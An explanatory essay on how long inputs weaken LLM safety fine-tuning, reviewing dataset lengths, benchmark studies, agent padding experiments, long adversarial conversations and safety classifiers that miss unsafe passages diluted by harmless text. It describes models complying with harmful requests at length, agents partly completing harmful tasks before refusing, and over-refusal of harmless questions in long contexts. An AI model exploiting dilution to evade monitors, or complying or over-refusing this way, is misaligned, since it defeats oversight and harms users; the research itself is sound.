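# Input length as a covariate shift problem for safety fine-tuning

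## What is the length mismatch in safety fine-tuning?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes a continuation of it, one token at a time. In English, a token is often a short word and sometimes part of a longer one, so a page of print comes to several hundred tokens. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. Input length is the number of tokens in everything the model reads before it responds: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), any documents, the earlier turns of the conversation and the request itself.

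The length mismatch is the gap between the mostly short prompts in public safety fine-tuning data and the much longer inputs that models often receive in use. Safety fine-tuning trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and respond safely to the rest. The public data for this training consist mostly of single questions a line or two long, but people use the models on contracts, code repositories and conversations that go on for hours. A model that behaves well on one-line questions may not do so at a hundred thousand tokens, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

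### How developers train a model to refuse

A model first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This teaches it to write fluently, but not to refuse requests reliably. Safety fine-tuning is the further training that teaches it to refuse, usually in stages.

Developers begin safety fine-tuning with example responses. For the request "How do I get into my neighbour's flat while she is away?", someone might write or approve a brief refusal that suggests ringing the neighbour or the building manager. Developers then train the model to make that response more likely. Next, an annotator compares two responses to the same request, perhaps the refusal and a set of tips on forcing a window, and marks the better one. Developers can use these preference pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that learns to score the preferred response in each pair above the other,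 and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model on the pairs directly.

The public datasets match these stages closely. For BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers about harmful topics, crowdworkers first judged each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe or unsafe. They then ranked the answers to each question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The paper that introduced the dataset, *BeaverTails* (2023), reports that the first release held 30,207 pairs built on only 7,774 distinct prompts. In the later, larger release, the workers agreed on the safety label about 82% of the time but on the harmlessness ranking about 61% of the time, so which response counts as correct is partly a matter of judgement even for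 a one-line question.

PKU-SafeRLHF, a related dataset, has the same two-sided design. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes each entry as one prompt with two candidate responses, and separate preferences for usefulness and safety. The preferences are separate because they can conflict. If a prompt asks how to get into a neighbour's flat, tips on forcing a window are the more useful response but the less safe one. Models are usually fine-tuned on answers before they are trained on preferences. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) followed this order, using BeaverTails answers, when a pretrained model could not yet answer questions adequately.

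These procedures don't require short inputs. An annotator could compare two responses to a request at the end of a 300-page document, but the widely used datasets contain very few such cases.

### How long the training inputs are

HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, is among the best known of these datasets. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that HH-RLHF conversations average 2.3 turns, with 18.9 tokens per user prompt and 78.9 per response. If a turn means one prompt with its response, an average conversation is about 225 tokens, which is less than a page.

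BeaverTails prompts are shorter still. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean of 16 tokens, a median of 12 and a maximum of 139 in a sample of 8,000 prompts, half of them unsafe. The question about the neighbour's flat is about fifteen tokens long, so it would be slightly above that sample's median. These counts cover the prompt alone, and a system prompt would add to them.

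Some safety datasets have longer prompts, but they are mostly long only compared with other safety datasets. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh et al., 2025) compared five public safety datasets and found median prompt lengths of 55 to 136 characters in three of them (Aegis, BeaverTails and AILuminate) and over 700 characters in the other two (WildGuardMix and GretelAI). At roughly four characters per English token, 700 characters is under 200 tokens. Before the analysis, Bennion and colleagues removed prompts of extreme length, including the longest ones, but removing a few outliers barely changes a median.

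Conversations are longer than single prompts. Hughes and colleagues also built a multi-turn set, half of it ordinary chats and half drawn from a dataset of toxic dialogues and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals). Its median length was 2,097 tokens and its longest item was 20,709. They used it to train classifiers that flag harmful input, not to train a model to refuse, but it shows that safety data of a few thousand tokens exist. The clearest exception is *LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which was built to address the lack of long safety data. It has about 17,000 training examples with an average length of 40,900 tokens, and the paper uses HH-RLHF and BeaverTails as short-context comparisons.

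Safety tests have tended to use short inputs too. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) observe in *When Refusals Fail* that earlier safety evaluations relied on short prompts, and some newer ones still do. The 5,717 Kazakh prompts in *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) average six words, and none has more than sixteen. A model trained and tested on short inputs can get an excellent safety rate, but that rate covers only the lengths where unsafe responses were least likely.

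All of these datasets are public, and commercial laboratories may well train on longer private material. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra, one of its strongest models, to respect safety and security boundaries and to resist attempts to get around its safeguards, but this general description does not include the length of the training inputs. The public figures are therefore only weak evidence about the leading commercial models, though they are good evidence about open research.

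### How long the inputs are in use

Hadeliya and colleagues report that context windows have grown about a thousandfold, from 2,000 tokens in OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) to 2 million in xAI's Grok 4 Fast. The specifications for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* give a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input may fill 922,000, enough for more than 76,000 BeaverTails prompts of median length. The model's successor, released on 17 November 2026, has the same limits, according to the software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra* (TrustList, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of one million tokens, if the cloud provider's listing reported by EconoTimes (2026) is right.

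Most inputs are far shorter than the context window allows. The million conversations that Zheng and colleagues gathered from public chat sites between April and August 2023 averaged two turns and 69.5 tokens per prompt, or around 570 tokens per conversation by the same calculation as before. That is only two to three times HH-RLHF's 225, so the short conversations researchers trained on in 2023 roughly matched the length of real ones.

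Prompts quickly grew longer. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed billions of requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to several hundred models. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000 by November 2025, while the average response rose only from about 150 to 400. Most of the growth came from programming requests, which routinely exceeded 20,000 input tokens, while prompt length in other categories changed little. However, an average like this can rise because a minority of requests became very long, and OpenRouter's traffic does not cover everyone who uses a chatbot.

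The largest figures for input length come from agents, which are models that repeatedly call a tool, such as a search or a computer command, read the result and decide what to do next. Each call to the model includes the history so far. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of 4,265 sessions and about 357,000 calls from 43 developers who used two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, between September 2025 and June 2026. The medians per call were about 119,000 tokens of earlier context, 875 tokens of new material and 214 tokens of output. The mean input was about 154,000 tokens per call. The median context was about ten thousand times as long as the median BeaverTails prompt.

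Some of that factor comes from counting calls rather than sessions. A long session contributes far more calls than a short one, so the typical call belongs to an unusually long session. The median session in the logs had one user request and 15 steps that followed a tool result, while the top 1% had more than 1,100 such steps. Sampling sessions at random instead of calls would make the typical input shorter. The developers were also logging their own research work, which doesn't represent how the general public uses the agent. The history also doesn't grow indefinitely, because the agent replaced most of it with a summary when the context neared its limit, which happened in about one session in ten.

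Still, context builds up for other developers too. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (Gretz, Halfon and colleagues, 2026) describes coding assistants, terminal agents and automated workflows that call the model tens or hundreds of times for a single task, and the input lengthens with every turn. The mismatch with public safety data is probably modest for everyday chat. For coding agents like those in the logs, inputs are two orders of magnitude longer than a whole HH-RLHF conversation and four orders of magnitude longer than a single BeaverTails prompt.

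### Notation and the definition of covariate shift

Write x for an input, meaning everything the model reads before it responds, and l for its length in tokens. The source distribution p is the distribution of inputs in safety fine-tuning. The target distribution q is the distribution of inputs in use, and it differs from product to product: a homework helper and a coding agent have different q. Each distribution splits into two factors:

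p(x) = p(l) p(x | l)  and  q(x) = q(l) q(x | l)

The factor p(l) is the probability that a training input has length l, and p(x | l) is the distribution of training inputs of that length. The figures above cover only p(l) and q(l). For the common public datasets, nearly all of p(l) lies below a few hundred tokens, whereas for coding agents much of q(l) lies around a hundred thousand. The conditional distributions p(x | l) and q(x | l) can also differ. A 20,000-token input in a training set may be a long jailbreak, while one in use is more likely to be source code.

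Let f be the model, f(x) its response, and y the correct response to x, which in the simplest case is either "refuse" or "comply". A loss L(f(x), y) measures how bad the response is. The simplest choice is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. Risk is the average loss over a distribution:

R(f; p) = E[ L(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from p

R(f; q) is the same average with (x, y) drawn from q. With this 0-or-1 loss, the safety rate is one minus the risk. A model that refused every request would have a perfect safety rate, so a more complete loss would also penalize refusing harmless requests. Developers can't observe either risk directly, so they estimate it from a finite set of examples. The estimate is sound only if the examples come from the distribution over which the risk is defined.

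Covariate is the statistician's word for an input variable. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, credit the definition of covariate shift to Shimodaira (2000). It has two conditions:

p(x) ≠ q(x)  and  p(y | x) = q(y | x)

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule that links an input to its correct response stays the same. In the running example, the developer's policy on break-ins is the same in training and in use, but in use the requests follow a long document or a day's conversation. It is debatable whether the rule stays exactly the same for long inputs.

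Two other kinds of change are easy to confuse with this one:

- **A changed response rule:** p(y | x) ≠ q(y | x), as when a developer revises its policy and the model should now answer a question it used to refuse.
- **A changed share of harmful requests:** p(y) ≠ q(y) while p(x | y) = q(x | y), as when break-in questions become twice as common but people word them as before. Kimura and Hino call this target shift.

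Under covariate shift, the average loss on training examples is no longer an unbiased estimate of the risk in use. If inputs of any given length have the same distribution in training and in use, and r(l) is the model's average loss at length l, then R(f; p) and R(f; q) are averages of the same r(l) with different weights, p(l) and q(l) respectively.

R(f; p) can be low even when R(f; q) is high. For example, a hypothetical model might respond unsafely to 1% of short inputs and 50% of long ones. If one training input in a thousand is long, R(f; p) is about 1.05%. If four in five inputs are long in use, R(f; q) is about 40%. If the training data contain no long inputs at all, R(f; p) doesn't depend on r(l) at those lengths, so r(l) there could be anything from 0 to 1.

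## Does safe behaviour weaken as inputs get longer?

Short training examples don't determine r(l), a model's average loss at length l, for long inputs, so researchers have to measure it. Ideally they would give the same model the same harmful request at several lengths and change nothing else, but a longer input needs extra text, which has content of its own. Three studies that come fairly close to this ideal suggest that safety weakens with length for many models, though by less than the best-known figures imply. They also suggest that most recent models still behave safely at 64,000 tokens if the harmful request is stated outright.

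### The same request with and without a document

The largest of the three test sets is *LongSafety*, by Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), which is separate from the training set of the same name by Huang and colleagues. Crowdworkers searched the web for documents on topics such as theft, fake news or self-harm. For each document they wrote three instructions that might draw an unsafe response, and the researchers kept the one that looked most likely to do so. The resulting 1,543 cases have documents averaging 5,424 words, or roughly 7,000 tokens. In the running example, the document could be a long report on burglary and the instruction would be the question about the neighbour's flat.

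Lu and colleagues gave each instruction to 16 models, once alone and once with its document. All 16 had a lower safety rate with the document. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, fell from 74.2% to 13.4%, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89.9% to 77.7%. Only Haiku and the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed above 55%. Among the eight open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B ranked second without documents and seventh with them, so a safety test with short inputs would have been a poor guide to choosing a model for work with documents.

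These rates describe hard cases, because the researchers deliberately kept the most provocative instructions. They also describe models from 2024 or earlier.

Another weakness of the comparison is that some instructions make little sense without their document. One is to rewrite an article so that it claims all wars are just. A model given no article may simply reply with a harmless request for one. Summarizing and rewriting tasks make up 361 of the 1,543 cases, so the safety rates without documents are probably somewhat too high. This can't explain the whole drop in safety, though, because safety also fell markedly on question answering, where most instructions work well without a document.

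### How much of the drop comes from the scoring rule?

A larger problem is how Lu and colleagues scored the long cases. They ran each one twice, with the instruction before the document and then after it, and counted the case as safe only if both responses were safe. Without a document there was just one response, so a model had two chances to fail on the long version and one on the short version.

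If length had no effect and a model gave a safe response with probability s in either order, the chance that both responses were safe would be s², assuming they were independent. Llama-3.1-8B's rate would fall from 74.2% to 55.1%, and Haiku's from 89.9% to 80.8%. Requiring both responses to be safe could therefore account for about a third of Llama's drop and three quarters of Haiku's, even without any effect of length. The table applies the same calculation to seven of the 16 models.

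| Model | Safe without document | Expected under the rule if length had no effect | Safe with document | Drop left to explain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 80.8% | 77.7% | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 88.4% | 76.8% | 11.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.3% | 71.1% | 48.3% | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.2% | 41.2% | 37.1% | 4.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 44.7% | 20.0% | 20.1% | none |
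| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 58.7% | 19.1% | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 55.1% | 13.4% | 41.7 |

Across all 16 models, the average drop shrinks from about 34 points to about 15. Mixtral's disappears entirely.

Independence probably overstates what the rule does, however. Some requests are easier to recognize as harmful than others, so a model that responds safely in one order is more likely to do so in the other. If s_i is the probability of a safe response to case i, then

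P(both safe) = average of s_i² ≥ (average of s_i)²

The two sides are equal only when every case is equally hard. At the other extreme, the two responses to a case always agree and the rule accounts for none of the drop. The true effect of adding the document therefore lies between the last column of the table and the raw drop. That range is 3 to 12 points for Haiku and 42 to 61 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Haiku's loss might be trivial, but Llama's is large even at the low end of its range.

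The order may also matter by itself. Lu and colleagues show one case in which Haiku responded unsafely when the instruction came first and safely when it came last, and a similar case for Llama-3.1-70B. They chose these cases as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common the pattern is. Separate safety rates for the two orders would have shown this and removed the problem with the scoring rule.

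The judge adds some error too. It used three copies of GPT-4o mini to assess each response. One listed the risks in the instruction, another summarized the document and the third gave a verdict. On 500 human-labelled cases, half of them safe, the verdict was right 92% of the time. The researchers dropped the summarizer for inputs without a document, so slightly different judges produced the two safety rates. Dropping it on the labelled long cases cut accuracy to 89.6%. Errors of this size could easily produce or hide Haiku's three-point remainder, but could hardly produce a forty-point one.

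### Changing the document's content and length

To find the cause of the drop, Lu and colleagues ran two more tests on four models, two from OpenAI's GPT-4o series and two from the Llama-3.1 series.

The content test used 400 of the instructions. Each one appeared alone, with random words, with a document about a different safety topic, and with its own document. The three kinds of added text were the same length. All four models were least safe with the instruction's own document, while random words and off-topic documents gave similar results. The topic of the text clearly mattered, though less for the Llama models than for the GPT-4o models.

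*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) has a similar design, presenting unsafe questions alone or with random documents, on-topic documents, or a set that includes the answer. Models were generally more likely to answer a harmful question correctly when a document contained the answer. This is partly because a model may be willing to answer but not know how without the document.

To test the effect of length, Lu and colleagues took 200 cases with documents of more than 8,000 words and split each document into 100-word paragraphs. They ranked the paragraphs by relevance to the safety topic and built shorter documents from the most relevant ones, so each increase in length added less relevant text. The Llama models still became steadily less safe as the documents grew, which suggests that length itself was partly responsible.

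In contrast, the GPT-4o models' safety rates fell sharply between no document and 500 words, then barely changed as the document grew. Five hundred words is around 650 tokens, which is longer than most public safety training prompts but not long by any other standard. For these models, adding relevant text to a bare request seems to matter more than the length of that text.

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) found a comparable split on a different task, in which the user asks the model to do something harmless with harmful material. Lengthening the material while leaving its meaning almost unchanged had little effect on Gemma, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 Turbo, and the small fall in harmful responses came from confused replies instead of refusals. Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave considerably more harmful responses as the input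 approached the maximum length they could accept. These older models have context windows of only a few thousand tokens, so the weakening may depend on how full the window is as well as on the number of tokens.

Lu and colleagues also found that a safety reminder in the prompt recovered much of the loss. With the stronger of two reminders, which tells the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness, Llama-3.1-8B's rate on the long cases rose from 13.4% to 84.4%, and GPT-4o's rose from 40.4% to 95.2%. GPT-4o's rate without documents under the same reminder was 97.9%, and squaring that gives 95.8%, so length accounts for almost none of its remaining shortfall. The equivalent figure for Llama is 92.5%, which leaves a gap of eight points. The models could evidently recognize most of the harmful instructions in a long input, but often didn't respond safely without a reminder. The test covered only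 harmful instructions, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the stronger reminder would block.

### Agent tasks padded to 200,000 tokens

Seven thousand tokens is still short compared with the roughly 119,000 tokens of earlier context in a typical coding-agent call. Hadeliya and colleagues tested agents at that length and longer, using AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks such as making a fake video and posting it as real. The tools are simulated, so nothing is posted.

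The experiments used the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first. If an agent failed with padding in its input, the task itself was unlikely to be the reason. The padding consisted of random tokens, fiction, on-topic articles or descriptions of other tasks, placed either before or after the real task. The main results use random tokens placed after the task.

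| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grows | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | rise from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | falls from about 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | fall from about 80% at 200,000 tokens (two figures, below) | falls to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | dip slightly, then jump near the model's limit | falls by about 10 points |
| GPT-5 | stay very high up to 150,000 tokens | stable to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

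The paper gives two different figures for how often Grok 4 Fast refused harmful tasks. According to the abstract, refusals fell from about 80% to about 10% at 200,000 tokens. According to the results section, they fell by half from 80%, which would be about 40%. Together, these figures support only the claim that refusals at least halved.

For GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance fell more slowly when the padding came before the task than after it. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that a model handles a task description better when it is close to the point where the model begins to act. Coding agents often face the less favourable order, with the user's request near the start and hours of tool output after it.

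A small share of refusals also came late, after the agent had used at least one tool. An agent asked to plan the break-in might look up when the neighbour is travelling before refusing to continue. The benchmark would record a refusal, although the agent had already done part of the job. Late refusals became relatively more common with longer padding, particularly for Grok 4 Fast.

### Why refusal rates are hard to interpret when ability collapses

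An agent given a harmful task can refuse it, complete it, or try and fail. Ignoring partial completion, the three shares add up to one:

refused + completed + failed = 1

When a model rarely fails at the tasks it attempts, a fall in refusals means a matching rise in completed harm. This is roughly true of short questions, which almost any model can answer in some way. But with 200,000 tokens of padding, Grok 4 Fast couldn't complete even the harmless tasks, and its score on the harmful ones collapsed as well. Its lower refusal rate didn't lead to more harm in this test only because it could no longer complete the tasks, so the result doesn't show that the model is safe. A later version that kept its abilities at this length but not its refusals would be dangerous.

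Rising refusals are just as ambiguous. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tests models on harmless questions that rest on a false premise. As the context grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku's refusal rate rose from 0% to 89.6%. Claude Sonnet 5's reached 78.8% at 512,000 tokens. Because the questions were harmless, these refusals can't be evidence of good safety training. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect something similar in their own results and question whether refusal rates are a useful safety measure at these lengths.

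In the figures for GPT-4.1-nano, the share of harmful tasks the model did not refuse fell from about 95% to 60%, a factor of 0.63, and its performance on harmless tasks halved. Multiplying 0.63 by 0.5 gives 0.32, which is consistent with the roughly threefold fall in its score on harmful tasks. By this rough estimate, lost ability reduced the harm more than refusals did. Some of the lost performance on harmless tasks may also have come from refusals, which would make the two effects harder to separate but strengthen the doubt about what the refusals mean.

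A more informative measure would be the difference in refusal rate between harmful tasks and matched harmless tasks of the same length. If both rates rise together, the model is giving up more often. If only the harmful rate rises, it is probably becoming more cautious. A drop in the difference would be a warning sign that safe behaviour is weakening, regardless of the overall refusal rate.

### Harmful requests stated outright in a long text

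Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested newer models and used the same requests at every length. As a control for their main experiment, they took 100 harmful requests from an existing benchmark and inserted each one, word for word, at a random point in the text of a book. They ended the prompt with a neutral question that told the model to act on the inserted text. The prompts were 16,000 or 64,000 tokens long, and a short version left out the book.

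Across 15 models, the average safety rate was 100% in the short version, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. At 64,000 tokens, eleven of the models were still at 96% or higher, and DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 were at 91% or 92%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the outlier, falling from 100% to 72% and then to 55%. Without it, the average at 64,000 tokens would be about 97%, so it accounts for around half of the average decline.

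With 100 requests per setting, a difference of one or two points for a single model means very little. Gemini 3 Flash's 45-point fall is far too large to be chance. The larger Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 96% under the same conditions, so a good result for one model in a family doesn't guarantee a good result for another. Refusal rates were much lower throughout when the model had to infer the harmful aim instead of reading it.

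The scoring in this study was lenient. An automated judge rated each response from 1 to 5, and Fu and colleagues counted only a 5, full compliance, as unsafe. A response with half of the dangerous information would count as safe, and so would a response from a model that never found the request in the book.

When the researchers hid harmless requests the same way as the harmful ones, GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, handled 95% of them correctly in the short version, 90% at 16,000 tokens and only 75% at 64,000. Its safety rate on the harmful requests was 99% at 64,000 tokens, but it may have passed some of those tests only because it overlooked the request. The near-perfect averages are good evidence that models rarely complied in full, but weaker evidence that they recognized and declined the requests. The lenient scoring also makes Gemini 3 Flash's result more worrying, because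 all of its recorded failures were full compliance.

### Long conversations

An input can also become long one message at a time. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that, in conversations between a model and a simulated hostile user, the share of safe responses fell from nearly 100% in the opening turns to about 45% by the eleventh step. The decline continued in sampled conversations that the researchers followed to a depth of 101.

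The result is harder to attribute to length here because the requests changed as the conversation went on, and the user's messages became less safe along with the model's. After 30 or 40 steps, though, the safety rate of the user's messages mostly stayed near or above 50%, while the model's stayed lower and dropped again towards the end. This would fit a model made less safe by its own history in the conversation. But according to the paper, a message can pass the automatic safety check and still pursue a harmful goal indirectly, so accumulated context may not be the only cause.

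OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes the same pattern in real use. For example, when someone first mentions suicidal intent, ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis line, but many messages later it may give an answer that breaks its own safety rules. This admission comes from the developer, which has access to the conversations, but OpenAI does not report how often the failure occurs.

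Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. It also reported that an updated GPT-5 held up better as conversations about self-harm went on. The following May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long single conversations had improved further. The gain was 50% where the danger was suicide or self-harm, but only 16% where the user might hurt someone else. These gains are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50% relative improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The later tests also focused on danger that emerges gradually, so the new figures can't be added to the earlier 95%.

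### What recent system cards report

When developers release a model, they describe its abilities, risks and test results in a system card. System cards from September 2026 cover much stronger models than the academic studies do, but they don't plot safety against input length.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, "including across longer trajectories". This is encouraging, but the card breaks down its results on difficult requests by category of harm, and its multi-turn jailbreak results by how many attempts the attacker gets. Neither breakdown separates results by input length. The jailbreak tests also leave out the separate safety filters that run alongside the model. *LongGuard* (2026) examines the difficulties such filters have with long text.

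Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports single-turn and multi-turn safety tests separately. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and did about as well as Mythos 5 on the multi-turn tests. Only the capabilities chapter has a heading for long context. The number of turns is a poor substitute for input length, since one message with a contract pasted into it can be longer than fifty short exchanges.

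### Which models, requests and lengths show a gap

The gap is clearest in small open-weight models from 2024 when they are given a harmful instruction along with several thousand words on the same topic. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and InternLM2.5-7B each lose more than 35 points even after the most generous allowance for the scoring rule. The GPT-4o models show a gap between a bare instruction and one with 500 words attached, but little sign that it widens with longer inputs. For Haiku and Mixtral, the published figures are compatible with almost no gap.

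Newer models do much better when the request is explicit, at least up to 64,000 tokens, though Gemini 3 Flash is an exception. Explicit requests are also the easiest to refuse, because they appear word for word in the input and resemble the short prompts in public safety datasets.

There is little evidence at the input lengths coding agents use. Above 100,000 tokens, most of it comes from the four models that Hadeliya and colleagues tested, two of which had lost at least half of their ability on harmless tasks. Random tokens are also a poor substitute for source code and tool logs. None of these experiments establishes whether a current model that still works well at 200,000 tokens has a much lower safety rate at that length than on short inputs.

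## Is the cause length itself or what comes with it?

Padding a short request both lengthens the input and reduces the share of its tokens that bear on whether to refuse. The fifteen-token question about the neighbour's flat goes from being the whole prompt to about 0.2% of it when a 7,000-token report on burglary is added.

Long inputs may make models less safe because of their length or because of dilution, where added text reduces the share of the input that bears on the safety decision. Training on long inputs should fix the problem if length is the cause. If the cause is dilution, it would help only if the training inputs were about as diluted as those the model receives in use. The evidence points mainly to dilution, with a smaller effect from length, but most of that evidence comes from classifiers rather than models that respond to users.

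### Adding harmless text versus repeating the unsafe passage

Chen, Wu and Hu designed *LongGuard* to separate the two explanations. They tested 15 safety classifiers, or guardrails, which are separate models that label a prompt or response safe or unsafe. The count treats the strict and lenient settings of two classifiers separately. They took labelled passages from 17 public benchmarks and extended them to eight lengths between 256 and 32,768 words. In one version, they surrounded the passage with harmless Wikipedia text, so the passage's share of the input fell as the input grew. In the other, they repeated an unsafe passage until it filled the input, so unsafe text made up 100% of the input at every length.

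| How the input grew | Unsafe inputs caught at 256 words | Caught at 32,768 words | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text added | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 |
| Unsafe passage repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 |

At face value, about a third of the loss remains when there is no dilution, but this estimate is rough. Repeating the passage gives a classifier hundreds of chances to notice it, which could hide some of the loss caused by length. Repetition also produces very strange text, which a classifier might misjudge for reasons unrelated to length. The researchers also suspect that the longest inputs strained some classifiers' context windows.

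With added text, the classifiers' detection of unsafe inputs fell by half or more on average, but the rate at which they correctly passed safe inputs fell by only 1.3 points. So they were increasingly labelling unsafe inputs safe, rather than guessing at random. A few also failed to give a readable verdict, which counted as an error. WildGuard's detection rate fell from 86% to 0.1%, while that of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard fell from 84% to 69%.

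Other kinds of filler gave similar results. In a smaller test on six classifiers, detection fell by 41 points with chat logs, 35 with source code and 33 with Chinese text. Filler on the same topic as the unsafe passage reduced detection slightly less than random filler did, whereas Lu and colleagues found that on-topic documents were the most harmful for models that respond to users.

Classifiers also caught unsafe passages more often at the beginning or end of a prompt than in the middle, by 7 points in 256-word prompts and 31 points in 16,384-word prompts. Moving a passage changes neither the length of the prompt nor the passage's share of it, so length and share can't fully explain the missed passages.

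### Why added text draws attention away

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process each token by taking weighted averages over the tokens before it. The components that do this are called attention heads. A head gives each earlier token a score e, then turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

weight of token i = exp(e_i) / Σ_j exp(e_j)

The weights always add up to one, so every added token takes some weight from the others. Suppose one token in an input of length l has a score that exceeds all the others by g. Its weight is

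a = exp(g) / (exp(g) + l − 1)

With a gap of 8, exp(g) is about 2,981. The relevant token gets 2,981/3,980, or 75%, of the attention among 1,000 tokens, and 2,981/34,980, or 8.5%, among 32,000. Its share falls even though the gap is the same, because the attention is split among 31,000 more tokens.

| Score gap | 1,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 29% | 1.2% | 0.04% |
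| 8 | 75% | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| 12 | 99% | 84% | 14% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 90% |

To keep 75% of the attention at 32,000 tokens, the gap would have to grow from 8 to about 11.5, an increase of ln 32. The required gap grows only with the logarithm of the length, so a model that learned a slightly larger gap than it needed on short inputs would still have a large enough gap on considerably longer ones.

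The same formula shows what dilution predicts. If k tokens are relevant and s = k/l is their share of the input, their combined weight is

a = s·exp(g) / (s·exp(g) + 1 − s)

For a given gap, attention on the evidence (a) depends only on the evidence's share (s), not on length. When s is 1, as with the repeated passages, a is 1 at every length. However, the formula assumes that all the filler gets the same low score. A filler token that scores as high as the relevant one receives as much attention as about 3,000 ordinary filler tokens, so a token count can be a poor measure of dilution.

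In Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, this spreading out of attention is a theorem.

 Suppose every score lies between m and M. The top of the fraction is then at most exp(M) and the sum below it is at least l·exp(m), so

weight of any one token ≤ exp(M − m) / l

If the spread M − m stays fixed, every attention weight shrinks towards zero as the input grows. The researchers also proved that scores are bounded in any transformer built from standard layers with a finite vocabulary. Every head that attends to the whole input must therefore spread its attention thinly once the input is long enough, even if it focused sharply on short inputs.

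The bound may not limit a head's attention until the input is very long. When Veličković and colleagues gave Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the spread averaged 5.7 across its heads and ranged from 2.3 to 14.8. A head with the average spread can put at most about 7% of its attention on any one token at 4,000 tokens, or 1% at 32,000. But for the head with the widest spread, the bound has no effect until the input exceeds 2.6 million tokens.

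So trained models may partly compensate by relying on a few very sharp heads, learning larger score gaps, drawing on many relevant tokens at once, or amplifying a weak signal in later layers. A tiny model with one head has none of these options. The researchers trained one to find the largest item in sets of up to 16, and its accuracy fell from 98.6% at 16 items to 70.1% at 512 and 12.4% at 16,384. Sharpening its attention at test time, which helps little when a wrong item has the highest score, raised accuracy at 512 items only to 72.5%.

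### Does lost attention explain the missed passages?

*LongGuard* looked for this effect inside six of the classifiers by measuring attention from the last token before the verdict, averaged over all heads and layers. As harmless text extended the input from 256 to 32,768 words, attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, much less than the 128-fold drop that equal weighting would predict. With repeated passages, attention on the unsafe text rose slightly.

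Next, the researchers measured the score margin, the classifier's score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe". A positive margin means an "unsafe" verdict. Added text reduced the average margin in all six classifiers, and in several it pushed the margin below zero for many unsafe inputs. Repetition had no consistent effect. Attention, margin and detection also rose and fell together after they controlled for length, with partial correlations of 0.56 to 0.83 across 48 combinations of classifier and length.

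Across all 15 classifiers, detection fell by 18 points even with repeated passages, but in these six, neither attention nor the margin declined consistently under repetition. The length-related loss is probably concentrated in the other nine, and the attention analysis doesn't explain it.

In inputs of about 8,000 words or more, the researchers also hid everything except the unsafe passage, and detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they hid the passage and kept an equal amount of filler, detection fell to 24.0%. They conclude that the gain came from keeping the unsafe passage, not from shortening the input. I would expect this of any classifier, since it can't detect a passage that has been removed from its input.

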